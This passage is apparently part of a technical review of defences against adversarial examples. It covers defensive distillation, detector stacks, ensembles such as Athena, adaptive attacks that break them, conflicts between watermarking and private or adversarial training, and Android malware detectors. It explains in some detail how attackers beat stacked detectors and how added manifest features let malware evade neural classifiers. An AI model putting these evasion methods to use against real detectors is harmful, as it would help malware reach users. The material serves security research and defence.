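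### Results on MNIST

Papernot and McDaniel tested the defence on MNIST with a small convolutional network and 20 dropout passes per image. After ten rounds of training, the defended network classified 97.28% of legitimate test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for the same network without the defence. It assigned fewer than 1% of legitimate images to the outlier class. These false positives count as errors in the accuracy figure, so they may account for much of the 1.13-point drop.

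An attack on this network can fail in two ways. The network may still give the image its original label, which Papernot and McDaniel call recovery, or assign the image to the outlier class, which they call detection. They tested the network against the fast gradient method, the pixel-ranking attack from the 2015 paper, and AdaDelta, an optimization attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work and named after its search algorithm.

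| Attack | Error without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 90.8% | Recovers or detects a large share below an L2 distance of 4 |
| Pixel-ranking attack | 92.2% | Recovers or detects a large share below an L2 distance of 4 |
| Optimization attack (AdaDelta) | 96.0% | Leaves a gap at confidence settings from 2 to 2.5 |

The confidence setting is the κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack and is unrelated to the κ of 40 in the penalty. Papernot and McDaniel call the gap an "evasion window". It matters because the attacker chooses the setting and will find one that works by trying several.

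The L2 distance of 4 is also less impressive than it looks, because Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average distance of only 1.76 on an ordinary MNIST network. A defence can therefore withstand crude attacks at 4 and still fail against an optimized one at half that distance. Above 5, the attacks began to change the digit itself, for instance by partly erasing it, so a different answer from the network is no longer clearly wrong. The pixel-ranking and optimization results are less certain than the others because these attacks are slow and Papernot and McDaniel ran them on fewer images.

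Increasing the number of dropout passes improved the results up to about 20 passes and made little difference after that. With a higher α, the network caught more adversarial examples, but from 1.0 upwards it also rejected more and more legitimate images. The label formula can also produce invalid probabilities when α is above 1.0. With α = 1.2, the most uncertain image would get 1.2 for the outlier class and −0.2 for the correct one.

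### Comparing white-box and black-box attacks

The original defensive distillation had failed against transferred adversarial examples, so Papernot and McDaniel tested the extended version against them too. They trained substitute networks with the same architecture and data as the defended network, some undefended and some with the extended defence. They generated adversarial examples on these substitutes and gave them to the defended network. The error rates were similar to those of the white-box attacks, although the network assigned the transferred examples to the outlier class somewhat more often.

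Similar rates for white-box and black-box attacks are evidence against gradient masking, which should make the black-box attack do much better, as it did against the original method. A white-box attack follows the defended network's own gradient, so it fails if masking makes that gradient useless. A black-box attack can use the gradient of an undefended substitute instead, and the examples it produces will still fool the defended network if the weaknesses are still there.

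The undefended substitutes provide most of this evidence. A substitute with the same defence could have the same masked gradient, and attacks on it might fail for the same reason as attacks on the target.

The comparison cannot show that either attack was strong. A white-box attacker should normally do better, so equal results could also mean that the white-box attacks were weaker than they could have been. But these black-box tests were harsh, because the attacker knew the exact architecture and training data. Papernot and McDaniel note that the optimization attack's examples transfer less well between different architectures at a confidence setting of about 2, the setting where the gap appeared.

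### What the tests left out

All the results come from MNIST, which is a serious limitation because some earlier detectors worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary.

None of the attacks was designed specifically for a model with an outlier class. The fast gradient method only makes the correct class less likely, so it can push an image into the outlier class. Suppose an image has logits of 5 for the correct class, 2 and 1 for two wrong classes, and 3 for the outlier class. An attack that only lowers the correct logit to 2.5 is detected because the outlier logit is now the highest. The pixel-ranking and optimization attacks aimed at a real class, but Papernot and McDaniel chose that class at random. An adaptive attacker would try every real class, keep the one that needed the smallest change, and also search over the confidence setting.

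The experiments also cannot show which component produced the results, because Papernot and McDaniel did not train a version without the penalty, one with an outlier class but no dropout labels, or one with dropout labels but no second network. The experiments with α come closest to isolating a component, since a lower α weakens the outlier class, but they used only the fast gradient method. The penalty might have contributed nothing, as the printed formula would imply.

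No independent re-test of the extended defence appears to have been published. Later surveys describe it without running it again, so their summaries are not independent confirmation of its results. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) mentions that the extended version addressed the numerical instabilities of the original, and Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, repeat the finding that it was less likely to suffer from gradient masking.

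The record of similar defences gives little reason for optimism. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the designers of the thirteen defences they broke had already tried adaptive attacks, which is more than Papernot and McDaniel did. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be carefully tuned to each defence. No published attack has broken the extended defence, but nobody seems to have seriously tried to break it.

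### Later combinations that include distillation

Papernot and McDaniel suggested adding adversarial training, so that the network would learn to map adversarial examples to either the correct class or the outlier class. Later researchers combined distillation with adversarial training, but mostly without the outlier class or the dropout labels. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), which introduced the ARD method, examines whether students of adversarially trained teachers are robust, since students of ordinary teachers are not. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, trained students adversarially on a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's outputs. This mainly improved calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy.

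Distillation can also serve as the regularizer. According to *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021), Chen and colleagues distilled from one robust teacher and one ordinary teacher to reduce robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, a network keeps improving on its training examples while becoming less robust on new images.

Some recent work still recommends the older kind of defensive distillation. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of systems that learn by trial and error, cites Carlini's work as showing that defensive distillation is insufficient alone and must be combined with adversarial training and detection. It is insufficient alone, but it does not follow that it should be combined with other defences, because a defence that adds almost nothing alone may also add almost nothing to a combination.

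Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, tested defensive distillation and adversarial training on a classifier of skin-lesion photographs. Distillation reduced the success of attacks by 38% and adversarial training by 58%. Their best defence, which they call a hybrid, blocked 72% of adversarial inputs. It combined adversarial training with JPEG compression, median filtering and feature denoising, but did not include distillation. They did not report what each filter contributed or describe any attack designed to get through the filters.

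The results are weak evidence for any of the defences, partly because some of the figures are hard to explain. Distillation supposedly made the model 15% slower to run, but a distilled network normally has the same shape as the original and should take the same time. The hybrid supposedly preserved 89% of the original accuracy and lost only 3%, which cannot both be true unless the 89% is the accuracy itself.

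*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) is a better example of how to test a combined defence, although its two-part defence does not use distillation. The paper tested both parts of the defence together against AutoAttack and against a version of projected gradient descent that averages gradients over random draws, and reported the lower of the two accuracies.

This problem is smaller for adversarial distillation, because the finished student is an ordinary network with no filter or detector in front of it. A standard white-box attack on the student therefore tests the entire defence, although the attack may still be too weak. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example with three stages. First, a robust teacher trains a small student in the usual way. The student then stays fixed while its predictions help retrain the teacher. Finally, the retrained teacher trains the same student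 further.

Learning from a weaker network could easily damage the teacher, so CARD is selective about what the teacher learns from the student. For each unaltered image, it searches for a similar version that is easier for the student, and trains the teacher on the student's output for that version. It also searches for altered images on which the teacher's output differs most from the student's output for the original, and trains the teacher to reduce the difference. The method improved robustness in most settings tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a third image collection. Ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to measure their contribution, supported both retraining the teacher and returning to the student. A fair comparison must also give an ordinary student the same extra training with the original teacher, because longer training alone could change the result.

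*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* separates the components most clearly. Its method, AD-CERT, adds distillation to interval bound propagation, which calculates the range each value in the network could take if every input feature moved by up to ε. In the toy spam filter, the example message has logits of 1.7 for spam and 1.3 for legitimate mail. With ε = 0.05, the spam logit cannot fall below 1.45 and the legitimate logit cannot rise above 1.40, so no attack within the limit can get the message through. With ε = 0.1, the bounds are 1.2 and 1.5, which no longer prove that the filter will block the message.

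These bounds are cautious. At ε = 0.1, the calculation allows the legitimate logit to lead by 0.3, but the largest lead an attacker can achieve is 0.1. The bound for the spam logit assumes that *x*₁ has fallen to 0.5, and the bound for the legitimate logit assumes that it has risen to 0.7, which cannot happen in the same message. The slack grows from layer to layer in a deep network, so a network usually needs special training before the bounds can prove anything useful. AD-CERT's loss has one part for this and one for distillation:

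*L* = (1 − *w*) · KL( *p*ₜ(*x*) ‖ *p*ₛ(*x*′) ) + *w* · loss at the worst logits the bounds allow

The first part trains the student to give an adversarial example *x*′ the same probabilities that the robust teacher gives the original image. The weight *w* sets the balance. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 2/255, and a dash marks a measure that the comparison did not include.

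| Training | Accuracy without attack | AutoAttack | Provably robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (the teacher) | 88.67% | 72.41% | almost none |
| Distillation on unaltered images only | 89.89% | 30.72% | – |
| Distillation on adversarial examples | 88.64% | 73.62% | – |
| Interval bounds only | 67.49% | – | 55.99% |
| Interval bounds and adversarial training, no teacher | 78.82% | – | 64.41% |
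| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

Distillation on unaltered images lost most of the teacher's robustness. At the larger limit of 8/255, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.52%. A robust teacher is therefore not enough unless the student also trains on adversarial examples. Adding the interval bounds lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.62% to 68.39%, but allowed robustness to be proved for 65.08% of the images. The proof covers every attack within the limit, including adaptive ones, so this figure does not depend on the quality of the attacks used in testing.

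Most of the provable robustness comes from the bounds and adversarial training. Adding the teacher raised it by only 0.67 points at 2/255 and 0.43 points at 8/255 (from 35.41% to 35.84%). A second AD-CERT run at 8/255 with the same settings reached 35.60%, so the gain from the teacher there is not much larger than the variation between runs.

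## Separate defences stacked together: shared failures and conflicts

The extended distillation of 2017 built several defences into one network. Most security advice instead recommends stacking separate defences, so that an attack that gets past one layer meets another. The case for this is usually arithmetic. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that all three miss is

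0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the detectors all fail on the same inputs, the stack still misses 10%, and two of the three are useless.

False alarms also accumulate. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate inputs, independently of the others, and the operator rejects anything that any of them flags, the stack rejects 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The operator can reduce this by requiring detectors to agree, but then more attacks get through:

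| Operator rejects an input when | Attacks missed | Legitimate inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| any detector flags it | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| at least two flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| all three flag it | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

All these figures depend on independence, which can hold only for inputs chosen without regard to the detectors. An adaptive attacker searches for inputs that every layer misses. The 0.1% is the share of ordinary attacks that every layer misses, and it is a poor guide to how hard such inputs are to find.

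In a simplified geometric model, an attacker gets past each layer by moving the input a distance of at least 1 in a particular direction. If three layers have directions at right angles to each other, a single change of length √3, about 1.73, gets past all of them. If the directions coincide, a change of length 1 is enough. Stacking makes an attack much harder only if a change that gets past one layer tends to trigger another. For example, if the directions for two layers are 170° apart, the shortest change that gets past both has a length of about 11.5.

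### Three stacks and the cost of beating them

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked two combined defences whose designers had chosen the parts to complement each other, and a third that He and colleagues assembled from unrelated detectors. For each test, they sampled 100 images, dropped any that the network misclassified, and attacked the rest using Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with full knowledge of the defence. They compared the average change to an image needed to beat each part with the average change needed to beat the whole defence.

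Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, simplifies an image in two ways. Colour reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few possible values, which removes small changes to many pixels. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The detector runs the classifier on the original image and both simplified versions, then adds up the absolute differences between each pair of the three probability lists. It flags the image if the largest sum exceeds a threshold. For example, if the original gives (0.9, 0.1) and the filtered version gives (0.3, 0.7), the sum for that pair is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above the threshold of 0.3076 that Xu and colleagues found best on MNIST. They reported that the detector was right 99.74% of the time against the fast gradient sign method and the pixel-ranking attack, neither of which was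 adapted to the defence.

Abbasi and Gagné's "specialists+1" ensemble has one general classifier, plus two specialists for each class. One specialist learns to distinguish the classes that attacks most often confuse with that class, and the other learns to distinguish the remaining classes. For ten digits, this makes 21 networks. If the networks disagree too much about an image, the system treats it as adversarial.

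He and colleagues built the last stack from three detectors that Carlini and Wagner had already evaded individually: a network applied to the image, a network applied to the classifier's inner layers, and the feature density score. The stack flags an image if any of the three does.

| Defence | MNIST, average L2 distance | CIFAR-10, average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction (to 1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
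| Median filter, 2 × 2 pixels | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | 2.50 | not tested |
| Three unrelated detectors | not tested | 0.18, up from 0.11 |

The attack succeeded on every image against both feature squeezing and the specialists. One-bit colour reduction helped on MNIST because the digits are already nearly black and white, so rounding removes the attacker's changes and leaves the digit intact. With 2 bits the distance fell to 1.69, and with 3 or more it was about the same as without a defence. Median filtering with the 3 × 3 filter that Xu and colleagues had found most accurate on MNIST gave a distance of 1.29, slightly below the undefended figure, and a 5 × 5 filter made the attack considerably easier, at 0.61.

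Combining the two methods on MNIST raised the distance by 23% over colour reduction alone, to 4.76. He et al. call the resulting change very small, but that understates it. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, a distance of 4.76 alters each by 17% of its range, and Papernot and McDaniel saw attacks begin to change the digit itself above a distance of 5.

On CIFAR-10, the combination was surprisingly easier to beat than colour reduction alone, probably because the attack on colour reduction was inefficient. Rounding leaves no useful gradient, so He and colleagues ran the search on the network without it, checked after each step whether the rounded image happened to fool the classifier, and restarted from many random points. An image that beats the combined detector must give similar probabilities in all three versions, so it will nearly always beat colour reduction too. The 0.945 therefore probably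 overstates what colour reduction achieves. At 0.601, the change to each colour value is about 1% of its range, and the adversarial images had a lower average suspicion score (0.168) than the real ones (0.225).

The specialists raised the distance by 81%, but some of that increase may come from the attack's goal. He and colleagues required the attack to make every relevant network choose one random target class, whereas the baseline of 1.38 seems to come from attacks that succeeded with any wrong answer, which is easier. The specialists were also weakest, with an average distance of only 1.86, when the target was a class that networks under attack commonly confuse with the original, although this is where they should have been strongest.

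### One objective for every layer

An attacker does not have to beat the layers one after another. For the specialists, He and colleagues added up the penalties for all the networks that could recognize the target class *t*:

minimize ‖*x*′ − *x*‖₂² + *c* · Σⱼ *J*(*F*ⱼ(*x*′), *t*)

*F*ⱼ gives the logits of network *j*, and *J* measures how far that network is from choosing *t*. The gradient of the sum gives the attacker a direction that helps against the networks taken together. Each step takes more computation than in an attack on a single network, but the search is otherwise the same.

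For the three detectors they used the maximum of the outputs:

*D*(*x*) = max( *D*₁(*x*), *D*₂(*x*), *D*₃(*x*) )

A detector's output is positive when it flags the image. Suppose the three outputs are −0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The maximum is 0.1, so the stack flags the image, and the attacker can use the gradient to lower the second output. Once that output falls to −0.3, the maximum is −0.2 and all three detectors accept the image. Any further search acts on the third output, which is now the largest. He and colleagues put this *D* into the merged function that Carlini and Wagner had used for single detectors, which adds a class for adversarial inputs, and ran the standard attack.

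To attack feature squeezing, the researchers followed the gradients of two copies of the network, one receiving the image and the other its filtered version. The colour-reduced version gives no gradient, so they used it only to check whether a candidate got past the detector. An attack can therefore get past a layer that gives no gradient, as long as the attacker can test candidates against it.

To see why three detectors cost so little extra, He and colleagues built adversarial examples against each detector alone and tried them on the other two:

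| Built to fool | Also fools the image detector | Also fools the inner-layer detector | Also fools the density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Density score | 21% | 18% | – |

Of the examples built against the inner-layer detector, 51% also fooled the image detector and 92% also fooled the density score. At least 43% must therefore have fooled all three, even though the attack targeted only one. The density score added almost nothing to either of the other detectors. Examples built against the density score transferred much less well, so the detectors do not all fail on the same inputs. But an attack using the combined objective only has to find some inputs that all three miss, and it found them with a 60% larger change that was still invisible.

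### Whether many diverse defences can be strong

These stacks had few kinds of defence. In reply, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argued in *ATHENA*, first titled *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, that small sets of defences are easy to beat but large and varied ones are not. Athena combines classifiers, each trained on images that have gone through one particular transformation, such as a rotation, a shift, compression or noise removal. Each classifier stops some attacks and misses others. Athena runs 72 of them on MNIST or 22 on CIFAR-100, and takes a majority vote or averages their outputs.

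Athena worked well against attacks that were built on the undefended network and not adapted to Athena. In one setting of the pixel-ranking attack on CIFAR-100, averaging the logits of all 22 weak defences gave an error rate of 34.64%, compared with 50.4% for an adversarially trained network and 52.25% for choosing a weak defence at random. Athena beat adversarial training and randomized smoothing in most of these tests, though at the strongest setting of four attacks it was 2 to 4 percentage points behind the better of the two. Variety also made bad combinations less likely. Meng and colleagues drew five random ensembles of each size, and the error rate of the worst one against a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 50% to 26% as the ensembles grew.

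In the black-box tests, the attackers could query a version of Athena with 12 weak defences. They trained substitute networks on its answers and used them to make adversarial examples. At a medium perturbation size, 60% of these examples fooled Athena, a modest improvement on the 72% that fooled the undefended network. A second attack, HopSkipJump, uses only the predicted labels to search for the nearest adversarial example. The examples it found against Athena within its query limit were much further from the original image than those it found against the undefended network.

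The white-box tests are more relevant to the disagreement with He and colleagues. Meng and colleagues wrote a greedy attack that picks one weak defence, adds a single-step perturbation against it, checks which other defences the new image also fools, and repeats. The attack stops when it has fooled enough of them or when the change exceeds a limit, expressed as a fraction of the image's L2 norm. The share of examples that fooled the majority vote rose from 7.4% at a limit of 0.05 to 71.8% at a limit of 0.275. At the higher limit, an average example fooled 18 of the 22 weak defences.

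Meng and colleagues stress how long these attacks take. The strongest examples took 34 seconds each, 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended network. That would matter to someone attacking thousands of images, but a fraudster who needs only one can easily wait. The size of the change is a better argument for Athena, since a perturbation whose norm is more than a fifth of the image's is often visible. However, the greedy attack adds separate perturbations together instead of looking for one that fools all the networks, so it probably changes the image more than necessary.

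They also tried an attack that optimizes against many weak defences at once, averaging over random rotations, shifts and noise. It became more successful as the attacker learned about more of the defences, without needing larger perturbations. This contradicts the case for Athena, which requires each added defence to force the attacker to make a larger change.

Finally, they put a detector based on Feinman and colleagues' code in front of the ensemble. On MNIST, the detector caught 89.8% of the white-box examples, and together the detector and ensemble handled over 90% of examples correctly at every strength. But the attacker knew about the ensemble and not the detector. Athalye and colleagues point out that an adaptive attack has to account for any change to the defence. By that standard, nobody tested the combined system adaptively. Carlini and Wagner had also already evaded both of Feinman's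 scores.

Meng and colleagues measure an ensemble's diversity as the number of test examples its weakest member gets right minus the number that every member gets right. If three members are right on 60, 70 and 80 of 100 examples, and all three are right on 40, the diversity is 20. The score is higher when members succeed on different inputs, but it leaves out how many inputs they all get wrong, which is more useful for security. In this example, the three could share anywhere from 0 to 15 failures and the score would still be 20.

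### Adaptive attacks on published combinations

Tramèr and colleagues broke three more ensembles, along with several defences that combined other methods. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with L-infinity limits.

| Combination | Limit | Accuracy reported | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks voting through an error-correcting code | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Networks trained with a penalty that makes them differ | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
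| Networks with different numerical precision (EMPIR) | 0.031 | 13.5%, at a limit of 0.1 | 1.5% |
| A gradient-masking layer with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The error-correcting code gives each class a string of zeros and ones, and each network learns to predict one position in the string. The system picks the class whose string is closest to the networks' outputs, so it should tolerate a few wrong networks. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy even when an attacker could change every pixel by half its range. This result should have been a warning, because a change that large can turn any image uniformly grey. The step that merged the networks' outputs used logarithms, which made the gradient numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the logarithms and used a loss based on logits, accuracy fell below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn and restarting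 the attack several times brought it below 5%.

The diversity penalty combines regularization with an ensemble. It trains the networks to give different probabilities to the wrong classes, so that an adversarial example for one should not transfer to the others. The original tests used only 10 steps of projected gradient descent, which was too few because the diversity made the attack converge more slowly. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and three restarts reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, removed the remaining accuracy.

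EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks, two of which store their numbers with very few bits. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities. This does not exactly match the attacker's goal, which is to fool any two of the three, but 100 steps were enough to break the defence.

Adding more tests to a detector can make it catch fewer attacks. One detector adds noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. Tramèr and colleagues attacked two versions of it by making each image's logits match those of a real image from another class. The version with one kind of noise caught 17% of the attacks, and the version with ten kinds caught only 10%. Each additional test produces some false alarms, so the designers had to make every test less strict to keep the total fixed. When Tramèr and colleagues also made the match robust to noise, the detection rate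 was zero.

They generally advise attackers to look for the parts a complicated defence depends on most, since beating one or two of them is often enough. Their results concern particular versions of ensembles and noise tests, and a better version might survive.

In the last row of the table, the added defence made the model worse. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, which makes the loss jump so much that its gradient is useless. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the model using gradients averaged over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each image, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone achieves on CIFAR-10. As with thermometer encoding, the masked gradient had weakened the attack used during training.

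### When one defence undermines another

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, looked systematically for such conflicts. They paired two training methods, adversarial training and differentially private training, with three ways of proving that someone has stolen a model or a dataset. Differentially private training limits the effect of each example on the weights and adds noise, so that the finished model reveals little about any individual record. Both methods act as strong regularizers.

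The three proofs of ownership work differently. A watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants by training the model to give preset wrong answers on 100 unusual images. Radioactive data adds faint perturbations to a tenth of the training images, so that a model trained on them has a lower loss on the perturbed versions than on the clean ones. Dataset inference leaves training unchanged and checks whether a suspect model responds to the owner's training examples as a copy would.

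Szyller and Asokan trained more than 1,000 models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. They declared a conflict if combining two methods reduced the watermark's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, or if it reduced ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack by more than 10. For radioactive data, the loss difference had to stay above 0.01. The results for FashionMNIST were:

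| Pair | What suffered | Alone | Combined | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark and private training | Watermark accuracy | 99% | 30% | Yes |
| Watermark and adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | 69% | 51% | Yes |
| Radioactive data and adversarial training | Loss difference | 0.191 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Radioactive data and private training | Loss difference | 0.191 | 0.11 | No |
| Dataset inference and either training method | Nothing measurable | – | – | No |

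Private training destroys the watermark because the watermark depends on the model memorizing 100 unusual images, which private training is designed to prevent. Radioactive data survives private training better because many marked images push the model in the same direction, so no single image needs much influence. Adversarial training defeats radioactive data completely by replacing every training image with an adversarial version, which removes the difference between marked and unmarked images.

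Szyller and Asokan were surprised to find that adding a watermark to an adversarially trained model made the model easier to attack, although the watermark kept working. They suggest that the watermark's odd, randomly labelled images create regions where an attacker can find a wrong answer close to the original input. On MNIST, robustness fell by only 7 points, too little to count as a conflict.

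Weakening one method did not help the other enough to be worthwhile. Szyller and Asokan also tried applying the training methods only to the main data and training on the watermark normally. With private training, this restored the watermark to 97% on MNIST and 99% on FashionMNIST, although it is unclear whether the privacy guarantee still holds. The conflicts with adversarial training remained. Dataset inference had no conflicts, but it sometimes flagged independently trained models as stolen.

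Conflicts are easy to miss when several companies contribute to one model. A data supplier might mark its images, a training service might add a watermark, and the company that deploys the model might ask for adversarial training. Each method could pass its own tests without any company testing all three together.

### Predicting conflicts before testing

The work of testing every combination grows quickly as defences are added. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) surveys earlier work on pairs of defences and proposes a way to predict which ones conflict. The defences it covers protect privacy, fairness and ownership as well as security. Some pairs help each other. Private training, for example, also limits the influence of poisoned examples. Other pairs conflict. A filter that removes outliers from training data can mistake records from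 minority groups for outliers and remove too many of them, which makes the model less fair. Researchers have reduced this problem by adjusting the outlier scores for group membership.

The simplest existing rule is to use at most one defence before training, one during training and one afterwards. Duddu and colleagues found this unreliable and replaced it with a short procedure called Def\Con. For two defences applied in a known order, it works as follows:

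1. If both act at the same stage, they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because this can override the earlier one. If the later defence changes only particular records or predictions, or nothing, they are compatible.
2. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier one relies on a weakness, as a watermark relies on backdoors. If it does not, they are compatible.
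3. If it does, they conflict when the later defence reduces that weakness.

Suppose a developer plants a watermark in the training data and later prunes the trained network to remove possible backdoors. The two defences are applied at different stages, and pruning weakens the kind of backdoor the watermark relies on, so the procedure predicts a conflict. For three or more defences, the procedure checks them in pairs and tries different orders within each stage.

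Duddu and colleagues compared these predictions with eight combinations from earlier work and 30 they tested themselves. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible and on conflicting pairs, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | 8 earlier combinations | 30 new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One defence per stage | 40% | 36% |
| Def\Con | 90% | 86% |

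The 86% is the more informative result because Duddu and colleagues had refined the procedure using earlier work. The new experiments used two collections of small images and fairly small networks, so this figure may differ for other kinds of data or model. The procedure also doesn't account for any loss of ordinary accuracy.

Def\Con can also predict a conflict correctly but for the wrong reason. It predicts that adversarial training conflicts with an earlier watermark because the training should suppress the watermark's backdoor. In Szyller and Asokan's experiments, the backdoor survived and the adversarial training became less effective. A developer who relied on Def\Con's explanation would have checked the watermark and missed the problem with the adversarial training.

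Compatible defences can still offer little protection together. The three detectors that He and colleagues combined do not interfere with one another, so Def\Con would presumably accept them, but together they barely slowed the attacker. *Amulet* (2025) describes a Python library that developers can use to test how defences and risks interact. Its security defences are adversarial training, outlier removal, fingerprinting and watermarking, so a developer would have to add defensive distillation.

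### Distillation, regularization and outlier detection together

No published test seems to cover the plain combination of defensive distillation, a regularizer and a separate outlier detector, so any account of how the three would interact is inferred from how each one works.

The clearest risk is that distillation hides the low confidence that many simple detectors treat as a warning sign. Suppose an ordinary network gives a clear image logits of (5, 2, 1) and an ambiguous one (2.2, 2, 1). Its confidence is 94% on the clear image and 47% on the ambiguous one, so a detector can easily tell them apart. Distillation at *T* = 100 would multiply the logits by about 100. The ambiguous image would then have logits of (220, 200, 100) and a confidence about 2 × 10⁻⁹ below 1. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent a difference that small next to 1, so the computer stores exactly 1 for both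 images.

Feature squeezing would lose most of its sensitivity too. If a distilled network gave two versions of an image the same label, their probabilities would usually be almost identical and the score would be near 0. If it gave them different labels, the probabilities would usually be almost opposite and the score would be near 2. Any threshold in between would give nearly the same result, so the operator could no longer trade missed attacks against false alarms. An attacker would only have to make the network give every version the same wrong label, by any margin, however small.

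The operator could avoid this by dividing the logits by *T* before passing them to the detector, which restores the graded probabilities. A detector that examines hidden features, such as the density score, should be less affected because it does not use the final probabilities, but the developer would have to refit it to the distilled network.

Def\Con would not predict this problem. It would classify the two defences as compatible because distillation acts during training, the detector acts afterwards, and distillation does not rely on a weakness that the detector removes. Its rules cover cases where a later defence damages an earlier one, but here distillation, the earlier defence, damages the detector.

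Distillation and regularization both act during training, so their order matters. If a developer distils a network and then trains it further with a gradient penalty, the later training may undo the distillation, as the first step of Def\Con predicts. Using both in a single loss avoids that problem but can make the results harder to interpret, because each can shrink the gradient by making the network overconfident. A filter on the training data is less likely to interfere with either. But Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization can increase the damage from poisoned examples that get past a filter. A developer who tunes the regularizer only against evasion attacks could therefore leave the model more exposed to poisoning.

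## Malware detectors over several years: monitoring and retraining

In most of the experiments so far, researchers carried out the attacks themselves on fixed datasets. Malware detectors face real attackers, who keep changing their software to escape detection. Large public archives of Android apps record roughly when each app appeared, so researchers can train a detector on one year's apps and measure how well it classifies later ones.

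### Altering malware so that it still works

DREBIN is a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. It describes each app by 545,333 binary features, such as whether the app requests access to the camera or contains a particular web address. A malicious app has 62 of these features on average.

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, trained neural networks on this data and attacked them with a version of the pixel-ranking attack. They had to adapt it, because an app either has a feature or lacks it, and the altered malware must still run. They therefore only added features, and only ones from the manifest, a file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it needs. An extra line there does not interfere with the app's code. At each step, the attack chooses the feature

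*j* = the absent manifest feature with the largest ∂*F*(benign)/∂*x*ⱼ

It adds this feature to the app and recomputes the slopes. It stops when the network classifies the app as benign or after 20 additions. Permission to change the phone's audio settings was one of the most common additions.

The main network had two layers of 200 units. Adding about 14 features on average allowed 63% to 69% of the malware that it had previously detected to evade the network, depending on the share of malware in its training batches.

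Grosse and colleagues first tried feature reduction, which trains the network on fewer features so that the attacker has fewer to exploit. It usually made the attack easier, because each remaining feature had more influence on the result. When the network used only manifest features, the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time, since the attacker could add any of those features. Keeping only the features that best distinguished malware from benign apps did not reliably help either.

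Defensive distillation did better, reducing the attack's success rate to around 40%, but on images it had reduced the rate to about 5% or less. The distilled networks also missed more unaltered malware, and one network's false positive rate rose from 4% to 6.4%. Part of the improvement may be due to gradient masking. The attack stops when no addition has a positive slope, and Grosse and colleagues did not adapt the attack by dividing the logits by *T*.

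They also continued training some networks on altered malware. For one network, training on 100 altered samples lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but training on 250 raised it to 79%. The 73% baseline is ten percentage points higher than the figure they report elsewhere for the same kind of network, so a change of six points could easily be due to chance.

### Why random test splits mislead

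Developers often test a classifier on a random part of their data. With malware, this means the classifier can train on apps that are newer than the ones it is tested on. Malicious apps come in families of close variants, and a random split will probably put at least one member of each family in the training data. A deployed detector has to classify apps from families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

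Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Benign and malicious apps must come from the same period. Otherwise the classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they use.
3. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

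The third rule matters because researchers usually report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of benign apps. If 100 out of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 malicious apps and 18 benign ones, which gives an F1 of 0.81. If 900 are malicious, the same detector scores 0.89.

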